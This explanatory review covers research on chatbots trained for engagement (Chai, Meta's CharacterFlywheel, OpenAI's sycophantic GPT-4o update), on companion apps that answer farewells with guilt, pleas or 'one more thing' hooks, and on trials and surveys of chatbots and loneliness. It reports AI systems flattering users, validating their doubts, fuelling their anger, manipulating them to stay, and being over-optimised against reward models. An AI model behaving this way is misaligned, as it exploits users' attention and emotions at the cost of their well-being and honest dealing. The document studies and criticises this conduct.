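Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, made longer conversations an explicit target in 2023. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models on signs that a reply had held a user's interest, such as whether the user wrote again. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score. In A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. The underlying model was very small by current standards, so the gains may not be the same size with newer models.

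Meta has since described a more elaborate process for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as improving the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is the average share of the test period in which people were active, and depth is the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all.

Meta develops each version of the model using conversations with the previous release. Trained annotators rank replies by how engaging they are, and those rankings supply the main reward in training. Other models, trained on live conversations, predict whether a user will write back within ten minutes or tap a thumbs-up, and help select training examples. Meta then tests the new version on randomly chosen users for a week before releasing it.

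Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of this increase may reflect better quality, since the share of the characters' replies that violated an instruction fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over the whole project.

An average also doesn't show whose use has increased. If 90 people send 10 messages a week and 10 people send 100, the average is 19. If the heavy users increase to 136 messages and nobody else changes, the average rises by 19%, to 22.6. A company would welcome that result, but all the extra use would come from the group most likely to include people with emotional dependence. The published figures don't show whether this happened at Meta.

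One of Meta's versions failed even though the reward model rated its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons based on users' conversations. Breadth barely changed, and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the chatbot too hard to score well on the reward model, and afterwards they aimed to keep the share of comparisons won below 65%. They caught the problem because they were measuring use, but neither engagement metric would have shown a similar fall in users' well-being.

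### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind involved both ratings and A/B tests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days for being too sycophantic. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May.

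According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including some to memory and to the use of fresher data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

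The model generally did well in automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had research under way on mirroring and emotional reliance, but none of its checks before release specifically tracked sycophancy. When it had to choose, OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' impressions.

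*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four OpenAI employees who said that people in the A/B test were more likely to return each day to this version, known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH was too eager to keep conversations going.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from March, was one of the updates that Sam Altman had called too sycophantic, so the rollback did not return ChatGPT to a neutral starting point.

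OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try early versions. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with personality or honesty, even when the A/B results looked good. In an earlier statement, it had promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The episode is strong evidence that ratings and return visits can favour a model that its developer soon considers harmful. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test of the new reward signal by itself. It is also unclear why people in the A/B test liked a model that others mocked within hours. The loudest critics may have been unusual users. Users may also enjoy compliments at first but find them irritating when repeated, which a short test would miss.

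### Replies that discourage leaving

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which gives the chatbot a chance to persuade them to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of very long ones.

To see how companion apps respond to a farewell, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each of six apps and classified the replies by hand. Manipulative replies included guilt ("You're leaving already?"), pleas not to abandon the chatbot, hints that the user would miss something, and role-played physical restraint.

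Such replies followed 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, promotes well-being and produced no such replies. Including it would lower the average to about 31%. Some of the replies were mild, such as "You're leaving already?", which a human friend might well say without meaning to manipulate.

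The next experiment tested whether these tactics work. After a 15-minute chat with an AI companion, 1,161 American adults sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. Their ratings are in the last column below.

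| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Promises "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one, and the promise of "one more thing" worked best. The paper reports that the largest increase was 14 times as many messages, but the averages in its results give nearly 16. Both ratios are large because people who received a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing. The promise added between three and four messages and less than a minute and a half to the conversation.

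People seemed to stay out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the promise made people more curious than a neutral goodbye did, but it did not increase how much they expected to enjoy continuing. It worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, so it did not need an established bond. In the first experiment, the other tactics seemed to work partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Among a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings.

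The setting makes the results hard to apply to everyday use. The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so nobody was leaving for an outside reason, such as the start of a shift. Anyone curious about the "one more thing" also has to reply to find out what it is, which guarantees some extra messages. The experiments did not follow people for weeks, so they cannot show whether repeated delays lead to emotional dependence or just annoyance.

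De Freitas and colleagues also do not know whether these replies came from developers' instructions or from the models' training. Engagement training could plausibly produce them, since a reward model that predicts whether a user will write again should give "one more thing" a high score. But the audit does not show a simple link between engagement training and manipulative replies. Of the five apps that gave such replies, Chai had the lowest rate, even though its researchers had published their method for lengthening conversations.

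### Chatbots and social media feeds

Chatbots trained for engagement use methods similar to those behind social media feeds, partly by design. Han and colleagues say they drew on recommender systems, which use clicks, views and likes to decide what to show people next. The two technologies may still affect people differently.

Research on social media shows that feedback can change behaviour. Li and colleagues cite a study in which people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage went on to express more of it. They also cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others and little difference for the rest. Neither finding necessarily applies to chatbots. Approval on social media comes publicly from other people, and a private compliment from a machine may have a weaker effect.

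A chatbot could have a stronger effect because it can respond to the fears and objections that users express and ask for more details. A company could use those details to give better advice or to make the next reply harder to resist. This is still a hypothesis, as is the tighter feedback loop that Li and colleagues propose.

### What companies say they optimise

OpenAI denies that it tries to maximise the time users spend in ChatGPT. "Our goal isn't to hold your attention," it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), adding that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it had changed how it uses feedback.

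In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but a return visit does not show why the person came back. A woman who gets help with her accounts every evening and a man who cannot fall asleep without talking to the chatbot would both count as daily users. The denial therefore covers time spent but not return visits, which OpenAI still treats as a measure of success.

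OpenAI remained under commercial pressure to raise that measure after the sycophancy episode. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising signs of mental illness, but some users had found it cold. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let people choose a friendlier personality. The memo shows that the company wanted more daily users, but not that it trained a model on return visits to get them.

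The evidence is more direct for chatbots built for companionship and entertainment, because Meta's and Chai's researchers name engagement as their goal. A company's incentive to encourage long conversations also depends on how it earns money. With a flat monthly subscription, an extra hour of chat brings in no revenue and uses computing power, so the company mainly needs people to keep subscribing. With advertising, the extra hour can bring in revenue. Several companion apps in the farewell study carried adverts, and many sold subscriptions or extras.

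Pillay (2026) reports in *‘We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands’* that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned after the company announced it would test adverts in ChatGPT. Hitzig feared that advertising would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules. Pillay also quotes researchers at Google DeepMind, who wrote that developers decide how human their chatbots seem and face "many commercial incentives to increase it". These are informed warnings about incentives, but neither shows that a particular company has changed a chatbot to make people dependent.

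### Warmth that users want

People may return to a chatbot because it helps them. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 adults in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Participants valued getting an immediate answer, having a listener who did not judge them and getting help putting their feelings into words, so a colder chatbot might have been worse for them.

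Many also knew the risks. They described dependence and one-sided validation, and some set limits or stopped while others carried on. It would be patronising to assume that people who understood this trade-off had been tricked, but their alternatives were often poor. One participant could not afford therapy even at a reduced rate, and another wanted a person to talk to but had nobody. Vecchione and colleagues therefore see continued use as a constrained choice. They also argue that the design of these systems deepens reliance, but their interviews cannot separate the effects of training from those of a lack of alternatives.

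Some people chose GPT-4o's manner even after its faults became public. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its replacement cold. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which it estimates at about 100,000 people. Their loyalty could reflect informed preference, emotional dependence or both, and the number of daily users doesn't show which.

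Too much warmth can also drive people away, so companies have a reason to limit it. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, moderate warmth attracted people more than the strongest setting, and the appeal of a warm chatbot faded with use. OpenAI withdrew its most flattering model after complaints, and people who read a companion's plea not to leave were far more likely to say they would quit the app. But companies have this reason only when users notice something they dislike. People talked longest when the companion promised "one more thing", and they were no more likely to say they would quit than those who read a plain goodbye.

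## Do chatbots make people more or less lonely over time?

Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less social connection than one wants, which is different from being alone. Conversations with a chatbot can ease it for a while, but trials lasting two to four weeks have found no lasting reduction. Users who keep returning to a chatbot are not necessarily any less lonely. Two studies that followed people for about a year found that more social use of chatbots was associated with more loneliness or lower well-being on some measures, though neither study can show that the chatbots were the cause.

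### Relief after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness immediately. In one experiment, participants rated their loneliness before and after a single session in which they talked to an AI companion, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. Another group talked to the chatbot believing it was human. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a person did and more than the videos did. People also underestimated how much it would help.

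Another experiment compared the companion with both an assistant that showed no empathy and a simpler chatbot that could do only basic tasks. The companion's advantage came partly from handling the conversation better, but mainly from making people feel heard, meaning they felt they had received attention, empathy and respect. In a final experiment, the researchers asked about loneliness only after the conversation and found the same benefit, which makes it less likely that the question at the start had prompted people to report an improvement.

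The companion also reduced loneliness consistently over a week of use. Erik Hermann, a marketing scholar, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the research shows companions can "reliably deliver momentary relief from loneliness". Repeated momentary relief can still leave a person as lonely as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's loneliness is 50 points each evening before she opens the app, 40 afterwards and 50 again by the next evening. Before-and-after tests would show an improvement on all seven days, but she would end the week as lonely as she began it. To find a lasting effect, researchers need to measure loneliness apart from the conversation and compare chatbot users with people who did something else.

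### Trials lasting weeks or months

Ruo-Ning Li, a doctoral student in psychology at the University of British Columbia, led a trial of this kind. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the team randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they did not know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. All completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, before the trial and on day 15.

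In a trial covered by 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by around 9%. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, left students in a less negative mood than journaling did, but it was no better at reducing loneliness. If the three groups were equal in size, each had only about 99 students, so the trial could have missed a small benefit from the chatbot.

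Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suggests that people feel they matter when they can support someone else, which a chatbot gives them no chance to do. The trial did not test this explanation separately. A simpler explanation is that a stranger at the same university might become a friend. Students with a human partner were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the trial ended.

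In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 who finished did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or on a social health questionnaire that included questions about belonging and satisfaction with social life.

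When asked on day 7, Replika users wanted company or support more than word-game players did, averaging 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with 1.46. The gap was similar on day 14 but had disappeared by day 21. Talking to Replika every day may have reminded users of the company or support they lacked.

Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants how human the chatbot seemed, for example whether it had feelings, intentions or consciousness. People who wanted more company at the start of the trial tended to see Replika as more human (a correlation of 0.40), but the study found no such link with initial loneliness. Those who saw Replika as more human reported a greater effect on their relationships with other people (a correlation of 0.52), mostly for the better. The researchers conclude that a chatbot may affect users' social lives partly through how human it seems to them.

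This conclusion is uncertain because nobody randomly assigned people to see the chatbot as human. Participants who saw it that way reported better relationships, but their scores for social health were no different. The pattern was weaker in the word-game group, where players who attributed human qualities to the games also reported a greater effect on their relationships (0.33). A game like Wordle is unlikely to have affected friendships by seeming human, so part of the correlation may come from people who give high ratings to everything.

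The two four-week trials described earlier also found no significant effect on loneliness or social health, but they compared versions of a chatbot and had no group that went without a chatbot. The main exception is a longer study reported by the psychology news site PsyPost. A group that talked to Replika was less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months, though the two groups had started out alike. The Replika group also had less social anxiety, more resilience and more confidence in social situations. These results suggest that a chatbot can have lasting benefits in some settings, but participants knew whether they had used the chatbot, and those who expected it to help may have given more positive answers on every questionnaire.

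### A year of ordinary use

Trials give chatbots to people who might never have chosen one, and usually limit how long they use it. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, instead followed people's ordinary use for 12 months. They surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, four months apart. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants said they had used a chatbot for social purposes, such as companionship, regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

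Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt over the previous four months and a broader measure of their overall sense of social connection. On both measures, lonelier people tended to use chatbots more four months later. Increased social use of chatbots predicted more emotional isolation at the next survey, but it did not significantly predict lower social connection.

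Elizabeth Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that people's sense of isolation can change within a few months, while their view of themselves as well or poorly connected is more stable. A broad measure can also dilute a narrow effect. Suppose a scale averages ten questions, and chatbot use worsens the answer to just one of them, by half a point. The average would change by only 0.05 points, which researchers might miss unless they looked at that question alone.

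The result for emotional isolation could also be a fluke. A single question usually gives a noisier measurement than several, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. The two measures may not disagree, since two effects can be similar in size even when only one is statistically significant, if the other estimate is less certain.

Folk and Dunn also asked about breakups, moves and other major events, but slowly developing depression could still have increased both chatbot use and loneliness.

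If loneliness and chatbot use increased each other, the loop was probably weak for most participants. The average frequency of social chatbot use did not change significantly over the year, and a strong loop should have increased it.

### Character.AI users a year later

Chatbots might make people lonelier by displacing contact with other people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, looked for this effect among American users of Character.AI. They surveyed 1,182 people at the start and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how willing they were to tell them personal things. The outcome was a six-question measure of well-being with only one question about loneliness, so the study is at best an indirect test of whether chatbots make people lonelier.

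People tended to keep using chatbots, and in more personal ways. Those who used them more intensely at the start were more likely to still be using them a year later. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbot as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217.

At follow-up, the more intense users had slightly lower well-being than people who had started the year with similar well-being and use. Each additional standard deviation in intensity was associated with well-being 0.08 standard deviations lower (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14), or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, judging by the spread of answers. Well-being a year earlier was a much stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.75.

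Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues multiplied these two associations to estimate how much of the link between chatbot use and well-being was accounted for by time with other people. For intensity of use, this gives −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02. The table gives the results for all three aspects of chatbot use, in standard deviations.

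| Chatbot use at follow-up | Link with time spent with people | Link with well-being through that time | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Zhang and colleagues estimate that less time with people explains only about 30% of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, although they conclude that it is the main explanation. The remaining links were larger than the part explained by time with people, but they were not statistically significant. Among the 331 participants who still used chatbots, the remaining link for intensity of use was significant, at −0.11.

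A bigger problem is that, although the study lasted a year, the researchers asked about time with other people only at follow-up, in the same survey as well-being and current chatbot use. The results therefore cannot show that anyone's contact with other people fell, which would have to happen if chatbots displaced that contact. A man who had always seen few people and turned to Character.AI because of it could have given the same answers. The researchers also repeated the analysis with simulated levels of use from earlier in the year. The closer these were to the first survey, the weaker their link with well-being. Recent use may matter most, or people may use chatbots more when they already feel bad.

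The study also lost 62.9% of its participants. About 704 of the 743 people who did not return had stopped using the website where the researchers recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intense use than those who did not. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second average comes from a group that was unhappier to begin with. The researchers adjusted their models for this kind of selection but acknowledge that they could not remove bias from differences they had not measured.

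The same team published another study of Character.AI users in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 people once. The team recruited for both studies through the same website, with the same entry requirements and payment. The survey dates overlapped, and the two samples were almost identical in gender, relationship status and length of time on Character.AI. Many of the same people probably took part in both, so the studies should not count as independent evidence.

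About 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, though 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People whose main reason was companionship had lower well-being, apparently by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The gap was larger among people who used chatbots intensely or disclosed more to them. When the researchers identified companionship users by how they described their chatbot instead, these users still had lower well-being, but intensity and disclosure no longer made a significant difference to the gap. The researchers acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot.

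Intense use by itself was associated with higher well-being in this survey but with slightly lower well-being in the year-long study. The two analyses adjusted for different factors, and only the year-long study adjusted for people's earlier well-being. Many of the same people probably took part in both, so the reversal shows how much the apparent effect of heavy use depends on how the comparison is made.

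### How a chatbot can comfort people and leave them lonelier

A chatbot can relieve loneliness in the short term and still leave someone lonelier in the long term if the relief fades and the conversations replace something with a more lasting effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the man in the opening example has a loneliness score of 60 each evening. Talking to the chatbot lowers it to 50, but it returns to 60 by the next day. Ringing an old friend would lower his usual score by a lasting half point per call, so after 12 weeks of two calls a week he would be at 48. If he feels so much better after chatting that he never rings anyone, he stays at 60 before each conversation and 50 after it, so even right after chatting he is lonelier than he would have been with the calls.

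The long-term effect of chatbots on loneliness depends largely on what the conversations replace. A user who also calls friends benefits from both the chats and the calls, while someone with nobody to call gets nightly relief without giving up any calls.

Nobody has yet shown that relief from a chatbot leads people to contact others less. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did for the first two weeks, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. But they used the chatbot for only about ten minutes a day, and people who want company don't always arrange to see someone. Researchers have since tested the idea more directly by having people stop using AI.

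Another possibility is that a chatbot satisfies only part of the need for connection. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed survey answers from 467 people who used AI socially and sorted them into five groups, from those who treated it mainly as a tool to those who felt an intimate bond with it. People's sense of care, closeness and belonging from the AI increased steadily across these groups, but their general loneliness differed only slightly. A single survey cannot show cause and effect, but people can evidently feel close to a chatbot and still be lonely.

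Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, told Fortune that talking to a chatbot does not make people feel known by another person. This is compatible with De Freitas and colleagues' finding that AI companions make people feel heard. A person can feel heard by a sympathetic stranger on a train, but being known usually takes a longer relationship with someone who has a life of their own.

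The surveys would also link heavy use with loneliness if people simply used chatbots more as they became lonelier for other reasons.

### Who seems to benefit

If a chatbot's effect on loneliness depends on what it replaces, people with few human ties should benefit most. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) found a pattern consistent with this in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a study of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. The 168 who used AI for companionship scored about 1.2 points lower than the others on a three-question loneliness scale, after adjustment for health, household circumstances and other factors. The difference was 1.6 points among people with relatively weak ties to family and friends, and 0.7 among those with strong ones.

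The survey covered one point in time and did not use a random sample. Older people who try AI companions may be unusually curious or sociable in ways that the adjustments missed. Still, the results differ markedly from those for Character.AI users, most of whom were under 36. Li's trial may also provide little evidence about isolated older people, because its participants were first-year students, who have many chances to meet others. Dunn, the trial's senior author, suggested that AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, but has also said that nobody knows whether they help the severely lonely.

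According to the coefficients in the Character.AI survey paper, people with few close friends or relatives had lower well-being overall, but the more intense users among them reported higher well-being than the less intense ones. For people one standard deviation below the average network size, each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with an increase of 0.36 in well-being, compared with 0.14 for people one standard deviation above it. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports the opposite, that intense use among people with smaller social networks was associated with poor well-being.

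Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of having friends. The same numbers would also fit a more hopeful interpretation, that chatbots help people who have few friends. Neither interpretation applies to people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, because companionship use was linked to lower well-being about equally whatever the size of their network.

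How people use a chatbot may matter more than how much they use it. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that problematic use, the size of people's social networks and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions) predicted loneliness, while the amount of use did not directly predict it.

Chen and colleagues found a similar distinction among the older adults who used AI for companionship. Users who scored one point higher on emotional dependence scored about 0.75 points higher on loneliness, on average, even after adjusting for how often they used the AI. By these estimates, a user whose dependence was roughly 1.6 points above average would be about as lonely as a similar person who did not use AI for companionship. Dependence and loneliness could each have caused the other.

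## Do chatbots change how people relate to one another?

A chatbot can affect a friendship without reducing the time friends spend together. Someone who feels understood by a chatbot within seconds may find that talking to a friend takes more effort, because the friend needs the background explained and might disagree. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies testing this idea with 3,075 American adults. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who talked to a neutral one, but the two groups spent about as much time with others. In a separate experiment, people who gave up AI for two weeks spent more time with others, even though most had used it for practical tasks.

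### The support people want from friends

Ibrahim and colleagues built both chatbots from the same version of GPT-4o but gave them different instructions. The sycophantic chatbot agreed with users and supported their reasoning, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. They also removed validating phrases from the neutral chatbot's drafts. Their results show the effect of affirmation itself because they compared sycophancy with neutrality rather than criticism.

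In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some rated how important it was to get each of four kinds of support from someone close to them, and the rest rated how important it was to get the same support from an AI. In the second study, 391 people discussed such a situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and then rated the support they had received. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

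| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI | Received more from sycophantic than from neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice and new perspectives) | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The sycophantic chatbot gave people more of the care and recognition they mainly wanted from friends and family, but neither difference in informational support, such as practical advice, was statistically significant. The studies did not compare the chatbot with a real friend, so they cannot show that it gave as much support as a friend would.

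### Expecting a friend to be harder work

In the third study, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally ask for advice. They discussed their situation with one of the two chatbots, then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (by 0.26). Both differences were somewhat larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

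A difference of 0.18 is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had used the sycophantic chatbot would expect more effort about 55% of the time. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the neutral chatbot may have made people expect less effort, perhaps by helping them organize their thoughts. Nobody actually had the conversation, which might have gone better than they predicted.

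Even a mistaken prediction could matter, though. If a chatbot has just told the man in the opening example that his old friends let him down, ringing one of them may seem tiring and unnecessary. If he doesn't ring, he won't find out that the call would have gone well.

### Three weeks of affirmation

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Sycophancy was most likely to do harm in such conversations, so its effects might be smaller in everyday ones.

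Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They preferred people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). There was no detectable difference in time spent with others (−0.03 standard deviations).

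This result is tentative, partly because Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure rather than one of their four main outcomes. Three of the main outcomes showed no significant effect: how well participants felt other people understood them, how highly they rated themselves, and their intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that they might be wrong. The researchers measured satisfaction weekly, but the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so the sycophantic chatbot may have lowered satisfaction or the neutral one may have raised it.

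The finding of no lost social time has a similar limit. Both groups spent the same amount of time with a chatbot, so if chatbots reduce social contact regardless of their manner, comparing the groups could not detect it.

Participants felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks passed, although it had no memory of earlier conversations. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues found the opposite trend, perhaps because people tire of displays of emotion faster than they tire of agreement. But the warmer chatbots in that trial were also more sycophantic, so this cannot fully explain the difference.

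In the fifth study, 500 people talked to all three kinds of chatbot, without labels, and chose the one they most wanted to continue talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Participants chose after three exchanges with each chatbot, and their preferences might change over a month.

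### What mediation analysis can show

To explain the lower satisfaction, Ibrahim and colleagues used mediation analysis, which splits the difference between two groups into a part that runs through some intermediate measure and a remainder. Their intermediate measure was the gap between how well participants felt understood by people and by their chatbot. People came out ahead by 0.56 points in the neutral group but by only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. The calculation, in points on the seven-point scale, was roughly:

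Difference in satisfaction (−0.19) = part through the narrower gap (−0.08) + remainder (−0.11)

The narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which participants judged other people.

The calculation cannot prove this, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the gaps. A woman who quarrels with her sister in the second week will probably feel less understood by people, which narrows her gap, and less satisfied with her social life, even if the chatbot had nothing to do with either. The risk of mistaking such effects for the chatbot's is high because half of the gap consists of how people feel about others, which is close to what the satisfaction question measures. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not by itself explain the lower satisfaction.

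The percentages from such analyses also cannot be added together. Feeling understood accounted for 59% of the increase in people's willingness to ask the sycophantic chatbot for advice, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and being in a good mood for 34%. These add up to 141% because they overlap, since someone who feels understood will often find the conversation helpful and pleasant too. Mediation analysis is more useful for choosing what to test next. Researchers could test the gap directly by coaching some participants' friends to listen better and leaving the chatbot unchanged.

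Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria used a similar analysis in a study of "emotionally intelligent" companions, published in *Psychology & Marketing*. According to *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026), they asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and talking to a chatbot that was either highly empathetic or rather generic. Students who read about the empathetic chatbot expected better psychological well-being but weaker connections with other people. Feeling close to the chatbot statistically accounted for both results. In a second experiment with 350 students, both effects were larger when students pictured the companion in their own room through augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the real world.

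The students were predicting their own reactions, so the headline's claim that chatbots "destroy" social ties goes well beyond the evidence. Their answers may partly reflect a common belief that people with chatbot friends neglect their human ones. The team also read online comments by Replika users, some of whom said they had lost interest in seeing their friends. Those comments describe real behaviour but don't show how common it is.

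### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reduces contact between people. The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked whether participants had sent messages from their ChatGPT accounts on any device. The one-day group served as the comparison. Because its task was similar, participants were less likely to guess the expected result or drop out.

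Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of these people, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also reported more in-person interactions (by 0.18) and more social support (by 0.10). In daily surveys, they reported interacting with more people, and the difference grew as the break went on. They did not spend significantly more time socialising over the whole period, but that difference also grew. They worked about as much as the one-day group, and their mood and general well-being did not improve significantly.

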